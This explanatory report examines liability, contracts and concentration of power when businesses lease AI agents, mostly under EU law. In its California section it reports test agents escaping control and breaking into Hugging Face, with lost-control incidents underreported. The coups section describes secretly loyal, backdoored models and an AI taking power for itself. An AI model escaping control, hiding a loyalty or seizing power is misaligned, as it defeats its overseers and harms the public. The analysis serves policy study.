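### Proof and disclosure

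The clerk would have trouble proving what the update did, because the robot's maker holds most of the evidence. Under the directive, claimants who make a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but it can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form people can understand.

If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

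A company has to disclose only the evidence it still has. The clerk has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but a vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing to hand over by then. The clerk would then have to rely on one of the other presumptions, such as the one for an obvious malfunction, which is easier to show when a collapsing shelf injures someone than when an agent's judgment subtly declines.

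### From directive to national law

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria had consulted on a ministry draft but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

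A directive binds governments, so people injured in a country that is late to adopt it into national law generally cannot rely on it against another private party. Judges there should still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

The national laws will also differ, even though the directive is meant to make them uniform. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not let manufacturers use the defence about the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult.

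It can be unclear when the new rules start to apply to a hosted agent. The old rules continue to cover products that were on the market before 9 December 2026, but an agent launched that October may have changed many times by the following summer. The law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Where safety laws set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A new model that can operate machinery might qualify, but a limit on the length of an agent's answers would not. Much of an agent's drift comes from changes like the length limit, so a court may have to decide whether a long series of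 them has produced a new product.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong and leaves compensation to other laws. Under the act, the vendor is normally the "provider", which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the wholesaler is normally the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. Most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan, but not those that pay invoices.

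If the wholesaler leased an agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, the vendor would have to design it to keep logs automatically and to let people oversee and stop it. The wholesaler would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to overrule the agent, and keep any logs it controlled for at least six months. If the wholesaler noticed a serious risk, it would have to stop using the agent and tell the vendor.

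An applicant rejected by the wholesaler could ask it to explain the agent's part in the decision. The act gives this duty to the deployer, here the wholesaler, which made the decision but cannot see the agent's weights or filters. If the vendor has updated the agent without telling the wholesaler, the explanation might describe how the agent worked before the update.

A deployer becomes a system's provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by telling the invoice agent to rank job applicants. The wholesaler would then owe duties that it could not meet without the vendor's help, since it could not alter the model. The vendor has to cooperate unless it clearly stated beforehand that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the vendor's terms can therefore leave the wholesaler without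 that help. When the vendor makes a substantial modification that it had not planned in its original assessment, it has to have the system assessed again.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, but the AI Act's high-risk rules will not be mandatory during the first year of the new liability regime. Makers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build on those models since August 2025.

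### What contracts do

Because the directive excludes business losses, the wholesaler has to rely mainly on its contract. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), vendors sell most agents on standard terms for hosted software, with little or no change. Those terms typically promise that the service will be available, not that it will do the work correctly, and in most generative AI contracts the vendor disclaims all liability for the accuracy of the output. That made some sense for a chatbot, because a person could check its answers before using them, but an agent may complete a payment before anyone can check it.

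Standard terms also commonly let the vendor change the service during the contract, so an update that makes the agent worse may not in itself breach the contract. The customer then has to find another promise the vendor has broken.

| Matter | Common standard term | What a customer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The service is available | Limits on error rates, measured on an agreed set of tasks |
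| Liability | A cap based on fees; no indirect losses | A higher cap for chosen risks, such as mistaken payments |
| Changes | Vendor may change the service | Notice of material changes and a trial beside the live version |
| Stopping | Vendor may suspend the customer | Customer may suspend the agent even if the vendor disagrees |
| Audit | Vendor may check the customer's use | Logs, instructions and version identifiers, including after the contract ends |
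| Indemnity | Copyright claims and data breaches, within limits | Claims by others over what the agent did |

An indemnity is a promise to cover what the customer has to pay a third party. Mayer Brown describes AI companies' indemnities as typically narrow and subject to many conditions. If an integrator promises its customer more than the model's maker has promised the integrator, it has to cover the difference itself or insure it.

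The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes several newer contract terms, including a period in which the vendor must retrain a model after serious problems. It notes that vendors may prefer to divide responsibility for legal compliance by who controls each process, such as training data or the way a customer uses the agent. The effect of this division depends on who writes the list of processes each party controls, although it sounds like the principle that liability should follow control. If the list assigns "deployment" to the customer, the wholesaler could be responsible for whatever the agent does after an update.

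Faegre Drinker suggests a contract in which the vendor sells the finished work instead of access to an agent. The wholesaler would pay the vendor to handle its invoices, and the vendor would answer for mistakes as an outsourcing firm does, whether it used people or software. The vendor would then be liable for the work it controls. This would probably cost more, and the wholesaler would have even less say in how the work is done.

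A small wholesaler can rarely negotiate most of this. National law may still give it some protection, because many legal systems don't let a company exclude liability for deliberate or grossly negligent harm.

### A payment to a fraudster

On a Tuesday night the vendor changes the invoice agent's harness so that it interrupts people less often, without telling its customers. The wholesaler's settings still require approval for any new bank account, but the agent now treats an account as known if a supplier has mentioned it in an email. The week before, a fraudster posing as the wholesaler's packaging supplier had emailed new bank details. On Wednesday the agent pays nine genuine packaging invoices of €4,800 each into the fraudster's account. Each is below the €5,000 limit, so nobody in the accounts department sees them. Three weeks later the real supplier asks for its €43,200.

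The wholesaler still owes the supplier that money, because paying the fraudster did not settle the debt. It might owe less if the fraudster had got in through the supplier's carelessly protected mailbox. The fraudster is liable for the full amount but has almost certainly disappeared.

The bank followed instructions that came with the wholesaler's credentials. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they don't match. If the bank skipped that check, it may have to refund the money. But a business that sends its payments in batches can opt out of the check, and the bank has a stronger defence if it sent a warning that the agent ignored.

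The vendor is the only party left for the wholesaler to claim against. The wholesaler can't recover under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company with a purely financial loss. In a contract claim, the vendor will point to its disclaimer for inaccurate output. The wholesaler has a good answer. It set a rule that new accounts need approval, and the update stopped the vendor's software from enforcing that rule as it was supposed to. A court is more likely to treat this as a broken promise than as an error of judgment by the agent, such as misreading an invoice.

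If the vendor leases its model from another company, the wholesaler has no contract with the model's maker and no reason to blame it here, because the fault was in the harness. If a change to the model had caused the payments, the wholesaler would normally still claim from the vendor. The vendor could then try to recover the money from the maker, subject to any cap in the maker's terms.

Suppose the agent costs €1,500 a month and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or €18,000. Even if the wholesaler wins, it bears the other €25,200 of its €43,200 loss. The cap also affects how carefully the vendor tests. Say 1,000 customers face the same risk, and another round of tests costing €300,000 would reduce each customer's chance of such a loss by one percentage point. The tests would prevent losses of 1,000 × 0.01 × €43,200 = €432,000 on average, which is more than they cost.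 But they would save the vendor only 1,000 × 0.01 × €18,000 = €180,000 in compensation, so it will skip them unless it fears for its reputation.

### Which records would prove it

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank records | Amounts, account, time and any name warning | Bank and wholesaler |
| Mailbox | The fraudster's email | Wholesaler |
| History of settings | New accounts required approval on Wednesday | Vendor; wholesaler if it saved a copy |
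| Agent's log | It read the email, paid and asked nobody | Vendor; wholesaler if the product provides detailed logs |
| Release record | The harness changed on Tuesday night, and for which customers | Vendor |
| Results of tests before release | Whether the vendor knew of the risk | Vendor |
| Model and filter records | Whether anything else changed that night | Vendor or model maker |

The wholesaler can prove from its own records that it lost the money. To blame the update, it also has to show that the harness changed and that the old version would have asked for approval. The company it is suing holds most of that evidence. Faegre Drinker notes that standard terms usually let the vendor audit the customer but not the other way round.

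Rerunning the events would give the best proof. The vendor could repeatedly give the same email and invoices to the old and new harnesses, with no bank connected. If the old version asked for approval in 49 of 50 runs and the new version in only 3, it would be hard to dispute that the update was the cause. But this works only if the vendor kept the old harness and either agrees to run the test or is ordered to by a court.

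The directive's rules on disclosure and presumed defects do not apply to this claim. National procedure determines how much disclosure the wholesaler can demand from the vendor, and Reed Smith points out that courts in some EU countries have traditionally ordered little. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A wholesaler can avoid much of this difficulty by negotiating for its own copies of the logs and keeping them for longer than a claim may take to arise.

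### The vendor's reply

The vendor can argue that the wholesaler chose the agent's permissions. The wholesaler connected the agent to its bank, decided that payments under €5,000 needed no approval, and could have asked the bank to pay only accounts on a fixed list. A different choice on any of these points could have prevented or reduced the loss. The wholesaler also knows exactly how much money it has exposed to the agent, which the vendor cannot know for each of its thousands of customers.

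This reply is strong when an agent makes a mistake within its permissions. If the agent had misread an invoice and overpaid a genuine supplier by €400, the wholesaler would have borne roughly the risk it accepted when it set the limit. The reply is weaker when the update changes what a permission means. The wholesaler agreed to unapproved payments to accounts it knew, but had no chance to accept or reject the vendor's new definition of a known account.

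Even so, the reply can justify reducing the wholesaler's claim. If the wholesaler had set a limit of €10,000 a day at the bank, only two of the nine payments would have gone through on Wednesday, though more might have followed later in the week. A court could hold the vendor responsible for the payments being made and the wholesaler partly responsible for how much was paid. This also gives vendors a reason to announce their updates, because a vendor that wants to hold customers responsible for their permissions has to tell them when those permissions change.

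### California's suit against OpenAI

People outside the contract can also be harmed, and its liability caps and disclaimers do not bind them. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

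No customer had leased these agents. OpenAI trained the model and built and ran the test, so control was not split between a vendor and a customer. The case tests whether a company answers for what its agents do when nobody told them to do it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, had removed their safeguards for testing and put them in a flawed environment. On that view, it does not matter that no employee chose Hugging Face as a target, because OpenAI controlled the conditions that made an attack likely.

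The suit relies on two California laws. One forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other deals with public nuisances, which interfere with rights a whole community shares. The California Attorney General announced the case in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) and complained that the public was bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The reply may help OpenAI if the court compares its precautions with those of other laboratories. It helps less if the court asks whether anyone should have run the test this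 way, because a danger known across the industry is easier to foresee.

Much of the case concerns the duty to explain. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Xinhua adds that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed 27 to the public. Fifteen states have demanded more transparency about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If the allegations are true, even a company that controls every layer of an agent may lack a reliable account of what the agent did, and outsiders may need a subpoena to get the account the company has.

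California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations. The penalties would be small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. They would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, or about $3.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. Penalties go to the public, so a business that lost money would need a separate claim. It could cite a ruling that such attacks are foreseeable, but if it had leased the agent, the vendor would first point to the liability cap in their contract.

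## Whether leasing concentrates power

In the fraud example, one overnight change to a harness exposed 1,000 customers to the same loss. A vendor with that many customers can have three kinds of power. Market power is the ability to raise prices or turn customers away without losing much business. Power over operations is the ability to change how customers' work gets done, deliberately or by mistake. Political power is the ability to influence a state's decisions or, at the extreme, take over the state.

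Training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of companies would do it even if they sold copies, so leasing is not the main reason there are so few vendors. Customers who owned copies could keep running them whatever the vendor did next. Leasing removes that option, so it adds most to vendors' power over operations.

### Market power

A vendor can charge a customer more if the customer would lose more by leaving. Suppose the wholesaler pays €1,500 a month for its invoice agent and a rival charges the same. Switching would cost €12,000 for new instructions and tests, or €500 a month over two years, and the rival's agent would make mistakes that cost another €200 a month. The vendor can raise its price to almost €2,200 a month before the wholesaler would save money by leaving. Even a vendor with a small market share could do this to a customer that would lose a lot by switching.

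The power to refuse customers matters most when a vendor competes with them. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an Anthropic investor's report on business spending, estimates that spending on the model makers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew to $10 billion. That raised the model makers' share from about a fifth to 70%. Many of the other sellers lease models from the companies they compete with, so a model maker could raise those sellers' costs or give its own agent a new model first.

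Estimates of which vendor leads depend on what they count. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) counts the US businesses that paid each vendor through Ramp, a business payments company. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports on a survey that asked organisations with at least 100 employees which platform they mainly used to coordinate their agents.

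| Measure | Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on models through APIs, 2026 | Menlo Ventures | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of businesses that paid the vendor, October 2026 | Kharazian | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Share that used its platform as their main one for agents, August 2026 | Marshall | 11% | 33% | 24% |

A few heavy users dominate any measure of spending. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The weakness of the survey of agent platforms is that its respondents volunteered. As the sample changed, the top-ranked vendor went from Microsoft to Anthropic, back to Microsoft and then to OpenAI within a few months.

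Economists often measure market concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. On Menlo Ventures' figures, the squares of the three vendors' shares added up to 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 in 2025 and 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067 in 2026.

Yet customers in this market switch easily. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from Ramp's data that businesses readily change models according to performance, price and restrictions on their data. Nordqvist's *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (2026) describes a study of US card payments, which found that consumers also often switch or cancel their subscriptions. Kharazian found that the average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21% in a month.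 Part of the drop may come from customers choosing cheaper models, but a vendor with a secure monopoly would have little reason to let prices fall so fast.

Many customers pay more than one vendor. In October, 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid for any AI. YipitData found that 37.8% of 17,130 US subscribers to Google's paid AI plans also paid Anthropic, OpenAI or Perplexity in the first half of 2026.

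Paying two vendors protects a company only if each could take over the other's work. A company's programmers might use Claude while its customer-service agent runs on GPT, and neither could quickly replace the other. Platforms that coordinate agents are probably harder to leave than models. Of the 75 organisations in Marshall's survey that used OpenAI's agent platform, 52 used it as their main platform. Asked their main worry about letting a model maker run such a platform, 28% of all respondents chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose lock-in. A third expected to combine a model maker's tools with outside ones by the end of the year, which would make leaving easier.

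### One bad update for everyone

A vendor with little control over prices can still disrupt thousands of businesses. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance every month that a bad update will hit their agent. As with shutdowns, sharing a vendor doesn't change the average, which is ten firms a month, but the variation around that average depends heavily on how many vendors there are.

If each firm has its own vendor and the vendors' mistakes are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far months typically stray from the average, is

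√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.

In about 19 months out of 20, between 4 and 16 firms get a bad update. If all 1,000 share one vendor, the standard deviation is

1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.

All 1,000 then fail together in one month out of a hundred, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is 11%.

Real markets lie between these extremes. If the firms divide among several vendors, the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × H), where H is the sum of the squared market shares, written as fractions. H is also a measure of market concentration, so the risk of shared failure rises with concentration. If each firm used one vendor, in proportion to Menlo Ventures' spending shares, the standard deviation would have risen from about 52 in 2025 to 63 in 2026. In 2025 no vendor had half the market, so at least 500 firms would have failed in the same month only if two vendors had sent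 bad updates that month, roughly a one in 5,000 chance. In 2026, with Anthropic at 55%, a bad update from Anthropic alone would be enough.

A large number of vendors can make customers look safer than they are. If ten companies sell invoice agents that run on the same model, a fault in that model would affect all their customers. Different models may also run on the same provider's cloud. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* points out that much business AI relies on a few cloud companies.

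A large vendor, however, can test each update on some of its customers first, which 1,000 small vendors cannot do. Suppose it sends each update to 50 firms and catches 80% of the bad ones there. On average, 0.01 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 2.4 firms a month then get a bad update, about a quarter as many as with separate vendors, and all 1,000 fail together once every 500 months. Sharing a careful vendor may therefore be safer on average, although the rare failures are still much larger.

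A vendor could also benefit itself by changing every customer's agent at once. If 1,000 wholesalers each let an agent choose where to spend €2 million a year, and an update moves 1% of that spending to a supplier the vendor favours, the supplier gains €20 million a year. Under the testing formula for updates, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the supplier's share of a wholesaler's orders takes about 39,000 orders before the update and as many after it. No single wholesaler is likely to have that many, but if all 1,000 pooled their records, each would need only about 39 orders from before and 39 from after. Customers may need to share their records to notice this kind of influence, because each normally sees only its own agent, while the vendor sees them all.

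### AI-enabled coups

Political power has usually required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on power by doing the work of people who might refuse. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discusses the threat in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which starts with how coups work without AI.

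Besides AI that openly obeys a head of state, the paper describes two dangers that bear on leased agents. One is that the leaders of a company or government might have exclusive access to AI that plans, designs weapons or breaks into computers far better than anything available to others. If that AI could also do AI research, a company slightly ahead could use it to build the next model and extend its lead. Leasing makes exclusive access easy to arrange, because the vendor decides which version customers get and can keep a better one for itself.

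The other danger is a secret loyalty, in which somebody trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve its users. The model would work normally in an army, a police force and several ministries until that person needed it. If it helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Whoever controls remote updates could add such a loyalty after customers had tested and adopted the agent. Owning a copy would protect customers from this later change, but not from a loyalty that was in the weights from the start.

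Critics can object to each step in this argument. AI may not be able to replace enough people, since guarding buildings and arresting opponents require soldiers or robots, and armies adopt new technology slowly. This is a good reason to doubt that such a coup could happen soon, but it is less reassuring over a longer period, or if a plotter needs AI only for a few decisive jobs, such as cutting off communications.

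Exclusive access may not last, because competitors are close behind. But outsiders can compare only the models they can use, and a company's best model may be unreleased. A three-month lead also matters more if AI research has sped up several times over.

A secret loyalty would be hard to build into a model and preserve. Employees might notice it in the training data, later training might weaken it, and one revealing action by the model would expose the whole plan. But customers' tests could miss a loyalty that is triggered only in rare circumstances. No commercial model is known to have had one.

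Someone plotting to seize power with AI would also have to trust the AI. After replacing human helpers with it, the plotter could no longer use those people to keep it under control, and it might take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a careless one who went ahead would make the outcome even worse.

Exclusive access seems a more plausible danger than secret loyalty. Vendors already restrict some of their strongest models to approved customers, often for good safety reasons, while a secret loyalty requires someone to deceive both colleagues and customers.

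### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes reinforce one another. A company that earns its money with AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and a government that taxes the company's profits depends less on workers.

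Each step can make sense for whoever takes it, and the process could happen "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". The paper still describes the possible result as an existential catastrophe, because people might not be able to regain their influence.

This could happen on a small scale in the wholesaler's accounts department. Five years after the department starts using the agent, the clerks who knew how to check an invoice have retired. The wholesaler still has the right to overrule the agent, but nobody there can tell when to do so. Hiring and training new clerks would raise its costs above those of competitors that rely on agents.

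An agent that the wholesaler owned would replace the clerks just as thoroughly as a leased one. Leasing affects who gains the influence the clerks lose, and at first this is largely the vendor. But the vendor's own managers may lose influence later, if companies that let AI make more decisions overtake those that wait for people. Competition among vendors restrains their prices, but it could also speed up gradual disempowerment in this way.

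*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose power for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, institutions have time to adapt. People may also keep political influence when the economy no longer needs their work. Governments listen carefully to pensioners, for example, who do not work. This is a good objection, but pensioners live among working people who expect to retire themselves. Oil-dependent countries may be a closer comparison, because their governments rely less on taxing citizens. Some of these governments ignore their citizens, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive if people build them first.

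Most businesses are still far from this kind of dependence. In Kharazian's data, the median business spends about $16 per employee a month on AI. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median is $10,200.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A customer that can run a good open-weight model has an alternative that no vendor can withdraw. The further that model lags behind the leading closed models, the weaker the alternative is.

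For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of abilities. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 had 368. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

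Averages over longer periods are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, up from three in its earlier estimate. The gap is wider for some abilities. Barry found a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on new work.

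The choice of benchmark can greatly change how far open models appear to trail closed ones. Raschka's index puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, only 71 days behind the closed models. By the measure SemiAnalysis uses, the same model was the first open one to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dated from early 2023, more than a year earlier.

Even ten months would hardly matter to the wholesaler, because last winter's models could already read invoices. The wholesaler might not need to run the model itself, either, because any cloud company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model if the model's licence allows it. The wholesaler could then lease the model from one company and move to another without changing models. Leasing gives a vendor much less power when competitors can offer the same weights.

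Open-weight models have 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, according to Menlo Ventures. If both shares cover the same market, customers pay less than a fifth as much per unit of use for open-weight models as for closed ones. These cheaper models should limit what closed vendors can charge for simple work. But closed vendors may gain an advantage on harder work by learning from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could train continuously on users' feedback, which the maker of a downloaded model does not receive. Leasing would then help the leading vendors stay ahead.

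### Countries that depend on foreign vendors

A business outside the United States that leases agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depends on the US government, because all three vendors are American and Washington could give orders to each of them. *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (Cawley, 2026) reports that small British businesses spend heavily on Anthropic, with OpenAI not far behind. Using all three vendors would protect these businesses against one vendor's bad update but not against a US export control.

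The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government order can cut off access to an AI model. By several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

The suspension first led to debate abroad. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Europeans saw it as a "wake-up call". Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) reported that proposals in India included a $5 billion annual fund and wider use of open-source models. Britain rejected a kill switch in September, according to Hale's *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The switch would not have reduced the country's dependence, because it could stop a foreign model but not keep one running.

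India's proposed fund would be small beside the industry it is meant to compete with. Menlo Ventures counts $177 billion of business spending on AI and $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent developing models, which implies development costs of about $100 billion a year. But a country does not need to match the leading vendors in everything. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Such a model could keep routine public services running during a suspension, even if researchers and programmers lost their best tools.

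Running somebody else's open-weight model is cheaper, but it involves a different foreign dependence. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further behind than China's Kimi. A ministry that runs Kimi on its own machines is safe from a remote shutdown, but it still has to test the model for hidden biases and depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions. American open-weight models may not always be available either. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

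Using its power often would also hurt the United States. The June order cut off American customers as well as foreign ones, and every further suspension would give foreign governments another reason to fund alternatives. The threat of suspension is therefore most useful to Washington if actual suspensions are rare.

### The danger of spreading weights

Governments that worry about concentrated power have a reason to want companies to publish the weights of every model, but criminals can use published weights too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of the open-weight model GLM 5.3 on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. For six releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. A hosted model might be able to do the same, but its vendor could close the attacker's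 account or add a filter.

The delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders time. If a closed model can find a new kind of flaw six months before any open one, software companies can use the closed model to repair their products before every attacker has the same ability. But the vendor also has exclusive control over that ability for those six months. A shorter delay would reduce both the vendor's power and the time for repairs.

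Having several strong vendors lease comparable models may be a reasonable compromise. Customers can leave a vendor that treats them badly, no single company controls every agent, and each vendor can still block dangerous uses. However, an attacker needs only the vendor with the weakest safeguards. A vendor that blocks more requests than its competitors may also lose customers to them, as Anthropic might have when Fable's new filter interrupted harmless debugging. Common minimum safeguards would reduce this problem, provided smaller vendors could afford them too.

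### Signs of rising or falling concentration

| Evidence | Rising concentration | Falling concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest vendors' share of API spending (67% in 2025, 86% in 2026) | It stays high as growth slows | New vendors take a lasting share |
| Prices | Established customers pay more than new ones for the same work | Prices fall for both |
| Moving a working agent to another vendor | Takes months | Takes days, with its memory and tools |
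| Failures | One bad update stops work across whole industries | Backups take over, and customers have tested them |
| Open-weight models on private tests | They fall further behind | They catch up |
| Countries with a competitive model | Only the United States and China | Several others |
| Models that vendors have not released | Much better than the ones they lease | About the same |

Changes in market share alone are weak evidence that leasing concentrates power, because a vendor can gain share by making a better product. It would be more worrying if a vendor raised prices or retired popular models early and its customers stayed. A second subscription counts as a backup only after the customer has switched its work over for a day and the work still got done.

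The last row matters most for exclusive access, and outsiders know least about it. They cannot learn what a vendor's unreleased models can do by surveying customers. Governments would need regular reports on the models vendors use internally, including results from the same tests vendors run on released models. Independent testers would need enough access to check the reports.

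## Ways to divide control between vendor and customer

The wholesaler cannot inspect its vendor's unreleased models, but it can negotiate the terms for the agent it leases and build its own safeguards. Seven arrangements would give customers a larger share of the five powers over an agent: changing it, stopping it, restoring it, observing it and deciding who may use it.

### Pinned versions and customer approval

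A long pin gives the customer part of the power to restore. If the wholesaler may stay on one model for three years, with a year's notice before that model is retired, it can try a newer model and go back to the old one. The pin also limits the vendor's power to change the agent, but only in the layers it covers, usually the weights. For equipment such as cash machines and medical devices, Microsoft sells a comparable edition of Windows that gets security fixes for years but no new features. An AI model is harder to maintain this way because a fix that needs retraining produces a new model, so the customer has to give up either the fix or the pin. The vendor also has to keep hardware running for a model that fewer customers use each month, and will probably charge for it.

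One way to divide control is to require the customer's approval for updates. The vendor still writes every update, but the customer can refuse it, as the Department of War could with new versions of Claude Gov. Customers of hosted software more often can preview an update but not refuse it. Salesforce, which sells sales and customer-service software, releases three updates a year. It lets customers try each one in a test copy some weeks ahead, and then upgrades everyone.

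Approval of an update is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Lonkar's proposed rules for accepting updates include fresh test cases and compulsory checks, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. A higher score elsewhere cannot make up for failing a compulsory check. If another AI grades the results, the customer should compare its grades with those from a trusted method, such as human review, for every new version, because an update can change an agent's style in ways that mislead the grader. A version that passes handles a small share of the real work before taking on all of it.

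These tests can catch faulty updates, but they also delay security fixes. Suppose 5% of updates are faulty, each faulty one costs the wholesaler €20,000, and a twelve-day trial catches 80% of them. The trial then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × €20,000 = €800 per update. But if the update fixes a security flaw that gives a fraudster a 1% chance each day of stealing €43,200, the chance of theft over twelve days is about 11%, and waiting costs nearly €5,000 on average.

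The wholesaler should therefore install an urgent fix at once and test it afterwards. But it has to trust the vendor to say which updates are urgent, and a vendor that dislikes waiting for approval could call many of them urgent.

### A copy in the customer's cloud or in escrow

A customer that runs the model in its own cloud account can keep the logs there, which gives it part of the power to observe, and can block network connections that the agent might misuse. However, most of the maker's power to change, stop and restore the model passes to the cloud company unless the customer runs the model in a closed network or on its own machines.

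*Digitale autonomie*, a publication by four Dutch regulators (ACM, AFM, AP and the central bank, DNB), recommends that organisations manage their own encryption keys and have fallbacks in the EU for data and critical software. A customer that manages its own key can make stored records unreadable to the cloud company. The key protects less while the agent is working, because the model normally has to read the records unencrypted.

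Under an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits the agent's weights with a third party, which releases them to the customer only if a specified event occurs, such as the vendor going bankrupt or closing the service. The customer can then restore the agent. Software companies have long deposited program code in this way. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, requires the companies that register them to deposit their registration records so that another company can take over if one fails.

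Placing model weights in escrow is riskier than placing registration records there, because every extra copy is another chance for someone to steal the model. No leading vendor of closed models is known to place its weights in escrow for ordinary customers. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but customers would need escrow most if the company ceased to exist.

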